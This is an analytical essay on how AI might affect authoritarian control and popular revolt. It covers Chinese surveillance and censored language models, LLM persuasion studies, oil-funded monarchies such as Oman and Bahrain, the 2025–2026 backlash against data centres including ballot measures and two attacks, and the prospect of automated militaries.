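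Xu thinks digital surveillance solves the ruler's information problem and Yang thinks repression makes it worse, but their conclusions may not conflict, because they measured different things. A system can report where a known petitioner is travelling whether or not she is honest, but software that estimates the public mood from what people write relies on them writing what they think. China's government may therefore be good at following its known opponents while remaining unsure how many other people agree with them, as the Stasi was.

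The police have more trouble finding opponents they do not already know, for a statistical reason that Anastasopoulos and Lian explain. Suppose one person in 10,000 is a serious threat and a system judges 99 percent of people correctly. In a city of a million, it would flag 99 of the 100 real threats, but also about 10,000 harmless people. Questioning them all would waste police time and make enemies, but requiring stronger grounds for suspicion would mean missing real opponents.

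Anastasopoulos and Lian are right that better AI cannot remove this trade-off, but it could make the trade-off much less important. A system that was right 99.99 percent of the time would flag about 100 harmless people in the same city. Even the less accurate system would reduce a million suspects to 10,000, whom the police could then check in other ways. Their stronger point is that people change their behaviour once they know what the system flags, so its accuracy may not last.

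### Language models as censors and persuaders

Most of this evidence predates large language models, which can interpret a whole conversation instead of searching it for forbidden words. Many claims about the political effects of these models are still forecasts, but researchers have measured some effects.

China requires companies to censor the models they offer to the public. Probe International's *Innovation Under Ideological Control* (2026) describes a February 2026 study by Stanford and Princeton researchers, which found that Chinese models often refuse political questions or give false answers. They differ less from Western models on less sensitive topics. Jennifer Pan, who co-wrote the censorship studies, gave Truex an example in the 2026 interview *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?* She was using the Chinese model DeepSeek to plan a trip to the Great Wall, and the whole chat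 vanished when the conversation reached Mao Zedong.

Censorship can also affect models without any such rule, because they learn from text that censors have already filtered. Amed and Knockel (2025), in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, warn that models trained on censored text are more likely to agree with the state. According to Fortune (2026), researchers writing in *Nature* found more than three million Chinese-language documents relevant to their study of state media in a public training dataset. Several American models reproduced distinctive phrases from state-coordinated media 3 to nearly 10 percent of the time. This shows that the models had seen the material, but not how much it changes users' beliefs.

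In the same interview, Roberts worried that people now get their answers from a few models, as they once did from a few television channels. A government that can block foreign models and regulate domestic ones could control much of what people learn. This is a forecast, but it extends Chen and Yang's finding, since people who rarely look for blocked news probably would not look for a blocked chatbot either.

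The best measurements of persuasion come from outside China. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. The conversations moved opinions by roughly 9 points on a 100-point scale, and the most persuasive versions tended to make more false claims. Pan doubts that such effects would carry over to ordinary life, where many messages compete for attention. Participants in an experiment agree to talk to the model, whereas people who distrust their government might not. However, rulers may only need to persuade a few thousand people to stay at home on a particular evening, without winning them over, although Roberts says that research on targeted messages has not found large effects so far.

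*Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models how rulers who need majority support might use cheap persuasion. If 90 percent of the public supports a policy that the rulers later want to drop, they must change the minds of 40 percent of the public, compared with only 1 percent if 51 percent supports it. A single elite that expects to change its plans therefore gains from keeping the public evenly divided. When two elites compete, each may prefer a more united public that the other would struggle to win over. The model concerns democracies, and Kunievsky did not test it on real events. If it is right, cheap persuasion could make it harder to form the broad coalitions that successful revolts usually need.

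Language models might eventually help with the dictator's dilemma too, by reading millions of complaints and summarising them for the leadership without relying on local officials. They are also trained on text from all over the world, so the data problem that Yang found in an older censorship model may affect them less. But people who know that a machine reads their private messages will be careful in those as well. Rulers would learn more from what people do, such as whom they meet and what they buy, because behaviour is harder to fake. Nobody has shown that a government can reliably judge its support this way.

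AI also has not replaced the people who run the system. Law reports that human censors still make the final decision in ambiguous cases. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) says that AI dramatically reduces the cost and labour of mass surveillance. One of the six systems it examines is the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which police in China's Xinjiang region use to flag people for investigation. Law thinks it is unclear whether AI has lowered the total cost, perhaps because a government that can watch people more cheaply may watch more of them. One Taiwanese estimate put China's spending on internal security in 2019 at 1,332 billion yuan, about 12 percent more than its official military budget.

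## Oman, Equatorial Guinea and Bahrain: rulers who do not live on their people's taxes

China's government watches its people closely, but it still needs them to work and pay taxes. Governments funded by oil need much less of their people's work and taxes, so they are the closest existing example of an automated elite. Some have given their people free schools and hospitals, while others have left them poor. This seems to depend partly on whether the rulers once feared a revolution. But in Oman, Equatorial Guinea and Bahrain, people cannot vote their rulers out, however well or badly they have been treated.

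### Two predictions about oil money

The economist Hossein Mahdavy gave the term "rentier state" its modern meaning in a 1970 essay about Iran. Hazem Beblawi later narrowed the definition to cases in which foreigners pay the rent, the money goes straight to the state, and only a few people help to produce it while everyone else spends or distributes it. Both men thought that a government with no need to raise taxes would be less accountable to its citizens. This is one part of the "resource curse", the idea that natural wealth can harm a country's economy or politics. *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross 2013) reviews the research that followed Mahdavy's essay.

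Some direct evidence links taxes to accountability. Ross describes a field experiment in Indonesia in which people monitored officials more closely after a treatment about taxation, but not after one about windfall revenue.

Scholars disagree about what such a government does with the money. Those who studied the Middle East mostly expected rulers to spend it on welfare to keep people quiet. Economists and political scientists who built formal models expected rulers to neglect their people, for two reasons. Schools and clinics help an economy grow, but a ruler who does not live on taxes gains little from that growth. Healthy and educated people are also better at organising against him.

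### Similar incomes and very different death rates

Oman and Equatorial Guinea are the standard examples of the two outcomes. Eibl and Hertog (2023), in *From Rents to Welfare*, point out that both received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Both were desperately poor in the early 1970s, and each then had a single ruler for decades. Sultan Qaboos bin Said took power in Oman in 1970, and Teodoro Obiang in Equatorial Guinea in 1979.

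In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 deaths per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, far below the Middle Eastern average of 32. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell from 263 to 109 and was still above the sub-Saharan average of 89.

Child mortality normally counts deaths before the age of five, while infant mortality counts deaths before the age of one. If the figures are labelled correctly, the true gap is even wider. The labels may be swapped, since 263 would be an extraordinary rate for infants alone. In that case the gap would be somewhat narrower, but it would not disappear.

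Timing is a bigger problem for the comparison. Oman has exported oil since 1967, but Equatorial Guinea did not produce much until the mid-1990s. For most of those forty years it was a poor country with a brutal government, so its slow progress before the oil boom is not evidence of how its rulers use oil money. But even after about fifteen years of large revenues, roughly one child in nine was still dying, and Eibl and Hertog report that hardly any state existed outside the security services. The president's small circle kept the money. In 2017 a French court convicted Obiang's son, the country's vice-president, of laundering embezzled public funds in France.

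### How a rebellion built Oman's schools

Oman's first ruler with oil money behaved much as the pessimistic models predict. Sultan Said bin Taimur, Qaboos's father, was obsessed with avoiding debt and stalled the few health and education projects he had started. He told British diplomats, "This is why you lost India, you educated the people." His 1968 budget gave 75 percent of spending to defence, 1.3 percent to health and 0.8 percent to education.

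A rebellion began in Oman's southern region of Dhofar in 1965. Most of its recruits cared more about hunger and oppression than about Marxism, and they could see that people in neighbouring Gulf states were getting richer. In 1968 the rebels adopted an openly Marxist programme and set out to take over the whole country. A second group formed in the north the following year and attacked the armed forces there in 1970. British diplomats and some of the Omani elite thought the government might fall. That July, Qaboos deposed his father with British help.

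Within days the new sultan, Qaboos, had ordered schools, clinics and water supplies. Government spending more than doubled by 1971, from 20.6 million to 46 million rials, and grew by another 70 percent in 1972. Oman had 3 schools in 1970 and 68 in 1973. In 1975 the government spent more than 500 million rials, 45 percent of it on defence and security. Qaboos also welcomed rebels who changed sides. His forces had beaten the remaining rebels by 1976, but they had British and Iranian help, so it is hard to tell how much the new public services contributed to the victory.

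The threat of revolt led Said's son and his foreign protectors to remove him, though it never persuaded Said himself to share anything. As Tullock would have expected, the danger to the sultan came from the people around him, but they acted because they feared the public. Much the same had happened in Abu Dhabi in 1966, when Sheikh Zayed replaced a brother who would not spend the oil money.

Oman's welfare continued after 1976, even though left-wing opposition had practically disappeared by the late 1970s. This is hard to reconcile with Acemoglu and Robinson's commitment problem, which implies that a ruler will take back his concessions once the danger has passed. Eibl and Hertog suggest that cutting an established benefit is risky because it gives people something to rally against. Rising oil income also meant that Qaboos could fund welfare without giving up other spending. When Omanis protested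 in 2011, he promised 50,000 jobs and a payment for the unemployed, so he evidently still thought they could cause trouble. He did not give them a way to remove him, and political parties remained illegal.

### Whether fear has the same effect elsewhere

Eibl and Hertog think that rulers with oil prefer to keep the money, but share it when an organised movement with mass support is trying to take over the central government. Separatists do not push rulers to share, because better national services will not satisfy people who want their own country. Plots within the elite do not either, since a ruler can pay off a few powerful people directly. Equatorial Guinea fits this account. Obiang came to power by overthrowing his uncle, and in 2004 the authorities in Zimbabwe arrested a planeload of mercenaries on their way to overthrow Obiang, but he has never faced anything like the Dhofar rebellion.

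Oil revenue lets a frightened ruler pay for both soldiers and clinics. Suppose he needs $40 million for the army. If he collects $50 million in taxes, he has $10 million left for everything else, including himself. If he collects $200 million from oil, he can fund the same army, spend $60 million on welfare and still keep $100 million.

To test this on other countries, Eibl and Hertog used expert ratings of the strength of anti-government movements in each country and year. They counted a country as oil-rich if it consistently received at least $500 per person a year from oil. For each country that faced a serious movement, they used countries without one to estimate how its schools and health care would otherwise have developed.

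In oil-rich countries where a movement was trying to take over the government, secondary school enrolment was 15 percentage points higher over the next fifteen years than this estimate. Access to health care and education also became more equal, although the education result was less reliable. Eibl and Hertog found no consistent improvement in oil-rich countries with separatist movements or in countries without oil, but repression increased after every type of threat.

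These results rest on few countries, only about half a dozen in some comparisons. The effect also seems to come from left-wing movements, which demand redistribution, and there is no clear sign of it after religious or fascist ones. Eibl and Hertog's evidence is decent support for the claim that fear makes oil-rich rulers generous. It only indirectly supports the claim that safety makes them neglectful, because Eibl and Hertog did not test whether oil-rich rulers who feel safe provide less than rulers without oil.

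### Bahrain in 2011

Opposition faded across the Arabian oil monarchies once their rulers provided welfare, except in Bahrain. The Al Khalifa family, who are Sunni, rule an island where most citizens are Shia. They had spent heavily on health and education since the 1960s. On 11 February 2011, as protests spread through the Arab world, King Hamad announced a gift of 1,000 dinars (about $2,650) to every family.

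Three days later Bahrainis began to protest anyway, and tens of thousands soon gathered at the Pearl Roundabout in the capital, Manama. Cordella and Onder (2020), in *Sharing Oil Rents and Political Violence*, found that handing out a large share of oil wealth can prevent conflict but that handing out a small share can trigger it. The king's gift was small, but the protesters wanted political rights, so a larger gift might not have satisfied them.

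Chenoweth's estimate that more than 6 percent of Bahrain's population joined the protests probably understates the share of citizens who did. According to the political scientist Mabon, about half of the country's 1.3 million residents are foreign workers, and few of them had any reason to march. If the estimate counts all residents, more than 12 percent of citizens took part. That is at least as large a share as marched in Iran in December 1978, two months before the shah's government fell.

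Bahrainis had much less to withhold than Iranians did. Trade unions called general strikes, but foreigners did most of the private-sector work. Most of the government's oil income came from an offshore field that Saudi Arabia's state company operates, so Bahraini strikers could not stop that income.

They also faced security forces with few ties to them. The monarchy had long hired soldiers and police from abroad, and the opposition accused it of giving citizenship to selected Sunni foreigners to change the balance of the population, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Foreigners make up the rank and file of the police, army and security forces, the NUS Middle East Institute (2018) reports. The government hired more during the revolt. The Express Tribune, a Pakistani newspaper, found an advertisement for a visit by Bahrain's National Guard from 7 to 14 March to recruit majors, military police,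 anti-riot instructors and cooks. Al Jazeera's *Pakistani troops aid Bahrain’s crackdown* (2011) reports that such recruits enlarged the National Guard and riot police by as much as half. A human rights activist told the channel that Bahraini Shia could not join.

On 13 March the crown prince offered talks about a parliament with full powers. The next day about 1,000 Saudi soldiers and 500 police from the United Arab Emirates crossed the causeway from Saudi Arabia. They mostly guarded important sites, which left Bahrain's own forces free to clear the roundabout on 16 March. The authorities then demolished the monument at its centre.

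The king appointed five foreign lawyers to investigate, and they presented their findings that November (Bassiouni, Rodley and colleagues (2011), in *Report of the Bahrain Independent Commission of Inquiry*). PBS reported that they found the security forces had used excessive force and torture, employers had purged Shia workers, and no evidence supported the government's claim that Iran was behind the uprising. Thirty-five people had died during the uprising. Amnesty International describes a decade of repression afterwards. In 2016 a court dissolved the largest opposition party.

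Oil may have had less to do with this outcome than the divide between Sunni and Shia. *Unconditional Loyalty* (Alsaadi 2025) examines autocracies in which an ethnic minority rules over a single excluded majority, and it counts religious communities such as Bahrain's as ethnic groups. Of these governments, 58 percent lasted at least 25 years, compared with 25 percent of other autocracies, and challenges to them were about seven times less likely to succeed. Alsaadi argues that members of the ruling minority stay loyal, even if they dislike the ruler or gain little from him, because they expect to suffer under majority rule. They pressure dissenters among themselves, join rallies and militias, and give the army reason to keep shooting. Alsaadi's cases also include Togo and apartheid South Africa, neither of which lived on oil. Such loyalty has limits, since the Assad government in Syria, another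 of Alsaadi's examples, fell in December 2024.

Bahrain's rulers had worked to keep Sunnis and Shia apart. The Washington-based Middle East Institute notes that the two communities formed alliances for reform in the 1930s, 1950s and 1970s, and that the government used divide and rule to stop them. In 1956 one opposition leader told the British that he could overthrow the government within twelve hours if they stood aside, but they did not. The Al Khalifa had been one of several competing tribes until British treaties in the nineteenth century made them sole rulers, and they have had a powerful protector ever since.

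### Whether oil keeps dictators in power

The wider evidence that oil hinders democracy is suggestive but disputed. Ross finds that no country with a high income from oil and gas has made a successful transition to democracy since 1960. Countries that became democratic early and stayed that way, such as Portugal and Spain, had little or no oil. A combined analysis of 29 studies found that oil had a negative effect on democracy. Oil seems mainly to help existing dictatorships last longer. There is much less agreement about whether it harms existing democracies.

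Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, objected that oil-rich countries might be undemocratic for other reasons. Using records going back to 1800, they tested whether countries became less democratic as their own resource income rose. They found no such link, and in some versions of the analysis more oil went with more democracy. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied that oil could not have helped many dictators before the 1970s, because foreign companies took most of the profit until governments nationalised the industry. When they reran the analysis with the same data and allowed the effect of oil to change after 1980, the harmful effect on democracy returned.

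Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, think this harm is largely confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. Tiny monarchies with oil survived to become independent countries, and the tiny monarchies that did not survive are missing from the data. After correcting for this, they found no evidence of a political curse. Indonesia and Mexico, both major oil producers, became democracies around the end of the twentieth century.

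The political scientist Thad Dunning argues that oil can even help democracy in very unequal countries. When the government has oil revenue to spend, the rich have less reason to fear that poor voters will tax them, which weakens one of the main motives for repression in Acemoglu and Robinson's model. An automated elite would still have reason to fear voters, because its machines would be the obvious thing to tax.

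Oil money does not guarantee that a ruler will keep power; the shah of Iran was overthrown despite having it. It has probably helped many dictators stay in power since the 1970s, but the best evidence comes from a few small monarchies that also had powerful foreign allies.

### Norway and Kuwait

When Norway found oil in 1969, it already had free elections, honest officials and an inquisitive press. The Intelligence Curse, a 2025 set of essays that extends the comparison with oil states to AI, quotes the economist Steinar Holden on these advantages. Norway invests its oil revenue in a public fund, which was worth more than $1.7 trillion in 2025, or over $300,000 per person. The essays also cite Masi and Ricciuti (2019), which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

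This is encouraging, but Norway is a weak test of whether democracy can survive once a government no longer needs its people's money, because oil provides only about 30 percent of state revenue and Norwegians pay high taxes.

Kuwait comes closer to such a test, because oil pays for nearly all of its government. For most of the time since 1963 it has had an elected parliament that could question and obstruct ministers, although the emir chooses the government. In May 2024 the emir dissolved parliament and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years, and Kuwaitis did not revolt. This shows how easily a ruler who does not depend on taxpayers can suspend elections, but it does not prove that Norway's voters would lose their power too, because Kuwait was never a full democracy.

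### Where the comparison with machines breaks down

Oil states still need many people. Qaboos needed soldiers to fight in Dhofar and teachers for 68 schools, and Bahrain's king had to advertise for riot instructors. Foreign recruits can go home, and their own governments can stop them from coming. Gulf governments also employ a large share of their citizens, who could refuse to work.

A ruler also gains little from oil until somebody abroad buys it. This gives foreigners leverage that the population lacks, as the American blockade of Iran shows. An elite whose machines produced its food, goods and weapons at home would depend much less on foreign buyers, although it might still need imported chips or minerals.

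Foreign protectors have also influenced how rulers treat their people, for better and for worse. British officials wanted schools in Oman because they feared a revolution, while Saudi troops helped Bahrain's king avoid sharing power. A ruler with enough armed machines might not need a protector, and would then have no ally who could press him to treat people better.

Oil can also run out or lose its value. Bahrain's reserves are small, and in 2018 its neighbours had to promise it $10 billion to prevent a financial crisis. Saudi Arabia is trying to build private business before demand for oil falls, which gives its rulers a reason to want educated and productive citizens, including women. *The Intelligence Curse* argues that rulers living on AI would have no such reason, because AI does not run out. Chips and power stations wear out, but if machines could build the replacements, the elite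 would not need other people for that either.

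## The backlash against AI in 2025 and 2026: what people angry about automation have done so far

Unlike Omanis or Bahrainis, Americans and Europeans who are angry about AI can vote out the people in charge. In November 2026, voters in dozens of American towns restricted data centres, which house the computers that run AI systems, and opponents of data centres won several high offices. Others marched, occupied a building site or smashed cameras, and a very small number attacked people.

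The most organised opposition concerns data centres rather than lost jobs. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists electricity bills, land use and local control among voters' concerns. The backlash is therefore only indirect evidence of what people would do if machines took most of their work.

### What the polls measure

*The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative*, an opinion article in Common Dreams, collects several 2026 polls of Americans. Pew reported in March that 50 percent were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, and Gallup found in the spring that 71 percent opposed building AI data centres in their area. In a Harris poll in May, 80 percent wanted the government to fund programmes to help workers move into new jobs. Quinnipiac found that only people earning $200,000 or more thought AI did more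 good than harm in daily life.

Polls find majorities against data centres, but the size of the majority depends on who is asked and how. FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) reports that six in ten people told Pew they would not be comfortable with a new one in their area. In an October poll by Ohio Northern University, 55 percent of Ohio adults opposed construction in their communities. A national Heatmap survey in August found 75 percent opposed, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026). Someone can be uncomfortable with a project without wanting to ban it, so these figures do not show whether opposition is rising or falling.

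Fears of extinction are harder to measure. The Nation's *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here* quotes the data scientist David Shor, who found that 64 percent of voters think it at least somewhat likely that AI "could pose a threat to humanity's survival". Voters who consider disaster possible but improbable might agree, so the figure does not mean that 64 percent expect disaster.

Because these polls are public, they have a political effect that the secret surveys of East German apprentices could not. Americans who dislike data centres can read in a newspaper that most of their neighbours agree, and they risk little by saying so.

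### Local votes on data centres

Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) traces the campaigns against data centres largely to Memphis, Tennessee, where Black-led groups challenged pollution from a data centre belonging to Elon Musk's company xAI. An organiser in northern Florida told the outlet that when he knocked on doors, people almost always brought up utility bills and data centres. Data Center Watch, a project of the security firm 10a Labs, counted $98 billion of American projects that local opposition blocked or delayed between late March and June 2025.

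On 3 November 2026, ten states held local votes on data centres. CNBC, quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026), reported 41 measures. Slade, Stockton and colleagues counted 47, of which 44 had passed, in *The midterms’ biggest loser is a political lesson*, a later article for the advocacy outlet More Perfect Union. Ohio passed 21. The industry's only clear victory was in Harwood, North Dakota, which has fewer than a thousand residents.

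Slade and colleagues report that 77 percent of the 265,967 votes favoured some restriction. The votes averaged fewer than 6,000 per measure and totalled about 0.2 percent of the number of Americans who voted in the 2022 midterms. The towns were also atypical, since more than half of the measures began as citizen initiatives, according to Capital B, often where opponents had already organised. The national polls suggest that data centres would lose in many other towns too, though perhaps by less.

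Voting avoids most of the collective-action problem that makes revolts rare. It takes an hour or so, nobody goes to prison for it, and the ballot is secret. Someone still has to collect the signatures for an initiative, but that is a much smaller sacrifice than founding an underground party.

Technology companies and their allies outspent the local campaigns by about 100 to 1, according to an estimate that Capital B attributes to the campaign group Data Center Resistance. Musk spent $474 million on Republicans, conservative groups and pro-AI candidates, the most any individual has given in one American election cycle. About $224 million of that went to Texas, where Slade and colleagues report that both of his preferred candidates lost.

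One Kansas measure imposes a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse it. This deals with a small version of the commitment problem, because the council cannot quietly approve a project once residents have stopped paying attention. But a company can often build in the next county, and state legislatures can usually override local rules. The measure also gives voters no say in what the companies do with AI.

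### Whether data centres decided bigger elections

Opponents of data centres also won statewide. In Texas, which had not had a Democratic governor for 31 years, Gina Hinojosa beat Governor Greg Abbott after calling for an immediate halt to new data centres. Senator-elect James Talarico wants to end the state's sales-tax exemption for them. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) cites an estimate that the exemption's cost is approaching $3.3 billion. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown called Senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers" and beat him 50 percent to 45.1 percent.

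Slade and colleagues found at least 47 successful candidates for Congress who had supported a national moratorium, 17 of whom took seats from Republicans. They did not report how many candidates with the same position lost, so the count doesn't show whether the position helped. Voters often turn against the president's party in midterm elections, and Donald Trump strongly supports data centres. Keith Durkin, a professor at Ohio Northern University, told FOX 2 Detroit that opposition was widespread but cautioned against assuming that it directly affected the results.

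More than half of midterm voters told one pollster that AI and data centres were a major or crucial factor in their vote. But voters can name several such factors, and may have chosen the same party without this one. The local measures are better evidence because they dealt only with data centres.

### The European protests

European activists relied more on demonstrations. On 6 and 7 November, a coalition called Stop Dirty Data Centres organised protests in about 16 countries. *Climate protestors storm Microsoft AI data center construction site* (Tom's Hardware) reports 85 planned locations. *Taking on AI, capitalism and ecological harm* (Turki, 2026) reports that the groups varied widely but all demanded a moratorium on new large data centres.

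The most dramatic protest was in Amsterdam, where more than 100 people entered the construction site of a Microsoft data centre. Some climbed a crane and set off flares, according to the Associated Press's *Protesters break into Microsoft data centre site in Amsterdam* (2026). Police reportedly detained 150 to 200 people on suspicion of trespassing, according to Mint's *Microsoft's $1 billion Amsterdam data centre project faces protests*. Microsoft said it respected peaceful protest but not unlawful or dangerous acts.

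Attendance elsewhere was modest. HeadTopics' *European Protesters Halt Microsoft Data Center Construction in Amsterdam* (2026) mentions a dozen people outside a data centre near Berlin, and reports that more than 1,000 people and representatives of about 40 local committees gathered in Milan on 10 October. The Milan crowd was barely large enough to count in Chenoweth's dataset of revolts, and the marchers wanted regulation rather than a new government.

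People whose main fear is human extinction have separate organisations. PauseAI, founded in the Netherlands in 2023, wants an international pause in the training of the most powerful AI systems. Its protest outside Google DeepMind's London office in June 2025 drew about 60 people.

### Two attacks in April

Early on 6 April 2026, someone fired 13 shots at the front door of Indianapolis city councillor Ron Gibson's home while he and his eight-year-old son slept inside. A note at the house read "NO DATA CENTERS". Five days earlier, a city commission had approved rezoning for a $500 million data centre that Gibson supported and many residents opposed. Police had not announced an arrest by late October.

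On 10 April a man set fire to the gate of the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and then threatened to burn down the company's headquarters. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, aged 20, who they say was carrying a document that called for killing AI executives and warned that AI endangered humanity. He has pleaded not guilty.

Nobody died in either attack. *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?* (McCabe, 2026), a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, examined the record of anti-AI violence. According to a summary in the Brazilian magazine Exame (2026), both attacks met the study's definition of terrorism, but it found no links between the attackers, no organisation directing them and no sign of independent attackers inspiring one another. ICCT, a counter-terrorism research centre in The Hague, looked at incidents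 in several countries and also considers it misleading to call them a coordinated transnational campaign, although it sees some coordination.

Threats and vandalism are more common. A township treasurer in Michigan resigned in May, citing death threats during a dispute over a data centre, according to The Soufan Center (2026), which researches political violence. By early September, people had destroyed more than 240 of Flock Safety's AI licence-plate cameras, though many of them may have objected to police surveillance in general. In June the FBI said it had stopped a plot against an event at the White House. Abrams (2026), in *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy*, notes that one suspect had been in contact with a group whose many complaints included data centres' water use.

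Abrams describes anti-technology violence as accelerating. That may be true, but two attacks in one week could also be a coincidence. Just Security (2025) criticised an earlier CSIS report, which McCabe co-wrote, for announcing a surge in left-wing terrorism based on five plots and attacks. That was a 400 percent increase, but only because there had been just one the year before.

### Whether AI makes violence more likely

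Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, a Canadian scholar of terrorism, makes a more developed case for expecting further violence. In an April 2026 study for West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, summarised by The Soufan Center (2026), he argued that AI is creating social conditions in which violence has grown in the past. It threatens people's jobs, gives governments and companies new power over them, disrupts their personal lives, and spreads faster than laws and welfare systems can adapt.

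Veilleux-Lepage's most original idea is the accountability gap, in which an automated system harms someone although nobody clearly decided to. For example, a woman may lose her benefits because of software whose designers finished their work months earlier and had never heard of her. People in her position may turn against whoever represents the system, such as a technology executive. If executives hire more guards, attackers may choose easier targets, such as local politicians who approved a data centre.

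Very few cases support this. If Gallup is right, roughly 190 million American adults oppose a local data centre, but CSIS found only two attacks that it would call terrorism. Veilleux-Lepage anticipates the objection and says that grievances are necessary for this violence but not sufficient. That makes the theory hard to test. Nobody can predict who will attack, or when, from a grievance that most of the country shares, and the theory would fit a quiet year as well as a violent one.

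The Indianapolis shooting came just after the commission had overruled residents, which fits the part of the theory that violence becomes more likely when people think peaceful methods have failed. An accountability gap is not obviously needed to explain the shooting, because Gibson had publicly supported a particular project, and somebody usually has to approve a permit in disputes over data centres.

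The CSIS study makes a similar point with South Africa, where the African National Congress formed an armed wing in 1961, after police had shot protesters at Sharpeville and the government had banned the organisation. Campaigns against nuclear power during the Cold War, by contrast, stayed mostly peaceful. Opponents of AI in 2026 could still win elections, and almost all of them chose lawful methods. This fits the idea that open elections prevent violence. However, one year cannot prove it, and most people would not shoot at a councillor's house whatever happened to their vote.

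### Unemployed graduates as leaders

In an essay written after the release of ChatGPT, Peter Turchin, a scientist who looks for mathematical patterns in history, compares workers with horses. Engines reduced the number of horses in the United States from 21 million in 1900 to 3 million in 1960, and the horses could do nothing about it. Workers without degrees have more power than horses, but Turchin argues that they cannot make a revolution without a counter-elite to organise their discontent and turn it against the ruling group.

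In Turchin's theory, counter-elites grow through elite overproduction, when many more people want elite positions than can have them. His main example is American lawyers, whose number rose from 1.5 per thousand people in 1970 to 4 in 2010. About a quarter of new law graduates who reported a salary earned around $190,000, while about half earned around $60,000, often with large debts. Turchin cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could automate 44 percent of legal work. If it does, he expects a mass of ambitious people with useful skills and nothing to lose, which he says usually led to revolution or civil war in the past.

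This would help with the first-mover paradox, because people trained to argue and organise might start a movement that others could join. Turchin notes that Robespierre, Lenin and Castro were all lawyers. But lawyers are common in every kind of politics, including the governments that revolutionaries overthrow. A list of famous rebels cannot show that a surplus of lawyers causes rebellion, and a rise in the number of lawyers may partly reflect more demand for them.

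Turchin's best-known success is a 2010 forecast that political instability in the United States would grow over the next decade. It did, but one broad forecast is not much of a test. The fifty-year cycle behind it rests on peaks of American violence around 1870, 1920 and 1970, and the peak expected around 1820 is missing. Historians also object to turning patchy records into numbers. In 2021 *Nature* retracted a paper on religion that Turchin had co-written using Seshat, the historical database he cites for the link between surplus elites and revolution. Critics had shown that the paper's result depended on treating missing evidence as evidence of absence.

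One reader of the essay objected that America has too few angry young people and no story of a better future to unite them. Turchin agreed that the number of people in the most rebellious age group has been falling since the late 2010s, but he considers age structure a secondary cause.

Evidence on graduates' job prospects is mixed and somewhat old. In August 2025, Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 percent relative to less exposed ones since late 2022. But 93.4 percent of law graduates from the class of 2024 had jobs ten months after graduating, the highest share the National Association for Law Placement had recorded. Turchin's warning about young lawyers had therefore not come true by early 2025, although AI has become much more capable since then.

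Elite opponents of AI companies do not have to be unemployed. Jacob Coxon quit his job at Anthropic in September 2026 and publicly accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", The Nation reports. Some of the backlash's leaders are established politicians, such as Hinojosa, a lawyer and state legislator. When a reader asked Turchin whether a reformer could still take power lawfully in the United States, he replied that it had happened before, in the Progressive and New Deal eras.

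### Who is watching the opponents

American police began treating some opposition to AI as a security problem in 2026. Android Authority's *Anti-AI activism might land you on a law enforcement watchlist* (2026) describes unpublished reports, obtained by WIRED, from the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security and fusion centres, where federal and local agencies share intelligence. The reports use the term "anti-tech violent extremism", which WIRED did not find in public documents from the FBI or the department. A New York report warned that rapid AI adoption might cause large protests that turn into unrest. A fusion centre in northern Virginia, which has one of the world's largest concentrations of data centres, listed observing and photographing them as suspicious.

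Police have good reason to look for the next person who might shoot at a councillor's home. Clara Broekaert of the Soufan Center, quoted in the Miami Herald, says that online threats have increased since early 2024 and more often name the officials who approve projects. But someone planning an attack and a resident preparing for a zoning hearing might both photograph the same building. Spencer Reynolds, a lawyer at the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, told WIRED that reports of such activity are very unreliable and let officers see what they want to see. He expects more surveillance of lawful opponents.

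In *A Silent Escalation*, Lubrano (2026) also warns against treating legitimate concerns about technology as a security threat. Abrams recommends that police focus narrowly on signs of violent intent while politicians respond to the complaints. If police keep files on people who attend meetings or sign petitions, some may stop taking part, and others may conclude that peaceful methods are useless.

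The monitoring did not prevent the November victories, which came five months after WIRED published its report. But a secret ballot protects voters better than it protects organisers, who must give their names when they speak at a public hearing or file a petition.

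## A state that no longer needs workers or soldiers: the arguments for and against a successful revolt

Opponents of data centres can hurt politicians and companies that still need votes, permits and workers. The rulers of a fully automated state, where machines did the work, the policing and the fighting, would need none of these. This scenario is hypothetical, and the evidence about it consists of theory, comparisons with oil states and early signs from the war in Ukraine.

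Several writers conclude that a revolt against such a state would almost certainly fail. Their case is strong if the machines obey and the rulers stay united, but neither is certain.

### What people would no longer be able to withhold

Noah Smith made the military argument in *Drones will cause an upheaval of society* (2014). He wrote that warrior-noblemen who trained all their lives ruled the battlefield until about 1400. A farmer could learn to use a gun in two weeks, so rulers came to need large numbers of ordinary people to fight for them. Smith thinks that need will end once robot armies cost less than infantry. The few could then do what they liked to the many, whatever the public thought.

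Smith's history is shaky, because guns were common on European battlefields by the sixteenth century but most European men could not vote until the nineteenth or twentieth. He also acknowledges that Stalin and Mao ran tyrannies in the age of the gun. But his point about robots does not depend on this history, because machines that always obeyed would never mutiny as soldiers did in Petrograd and Tehran.

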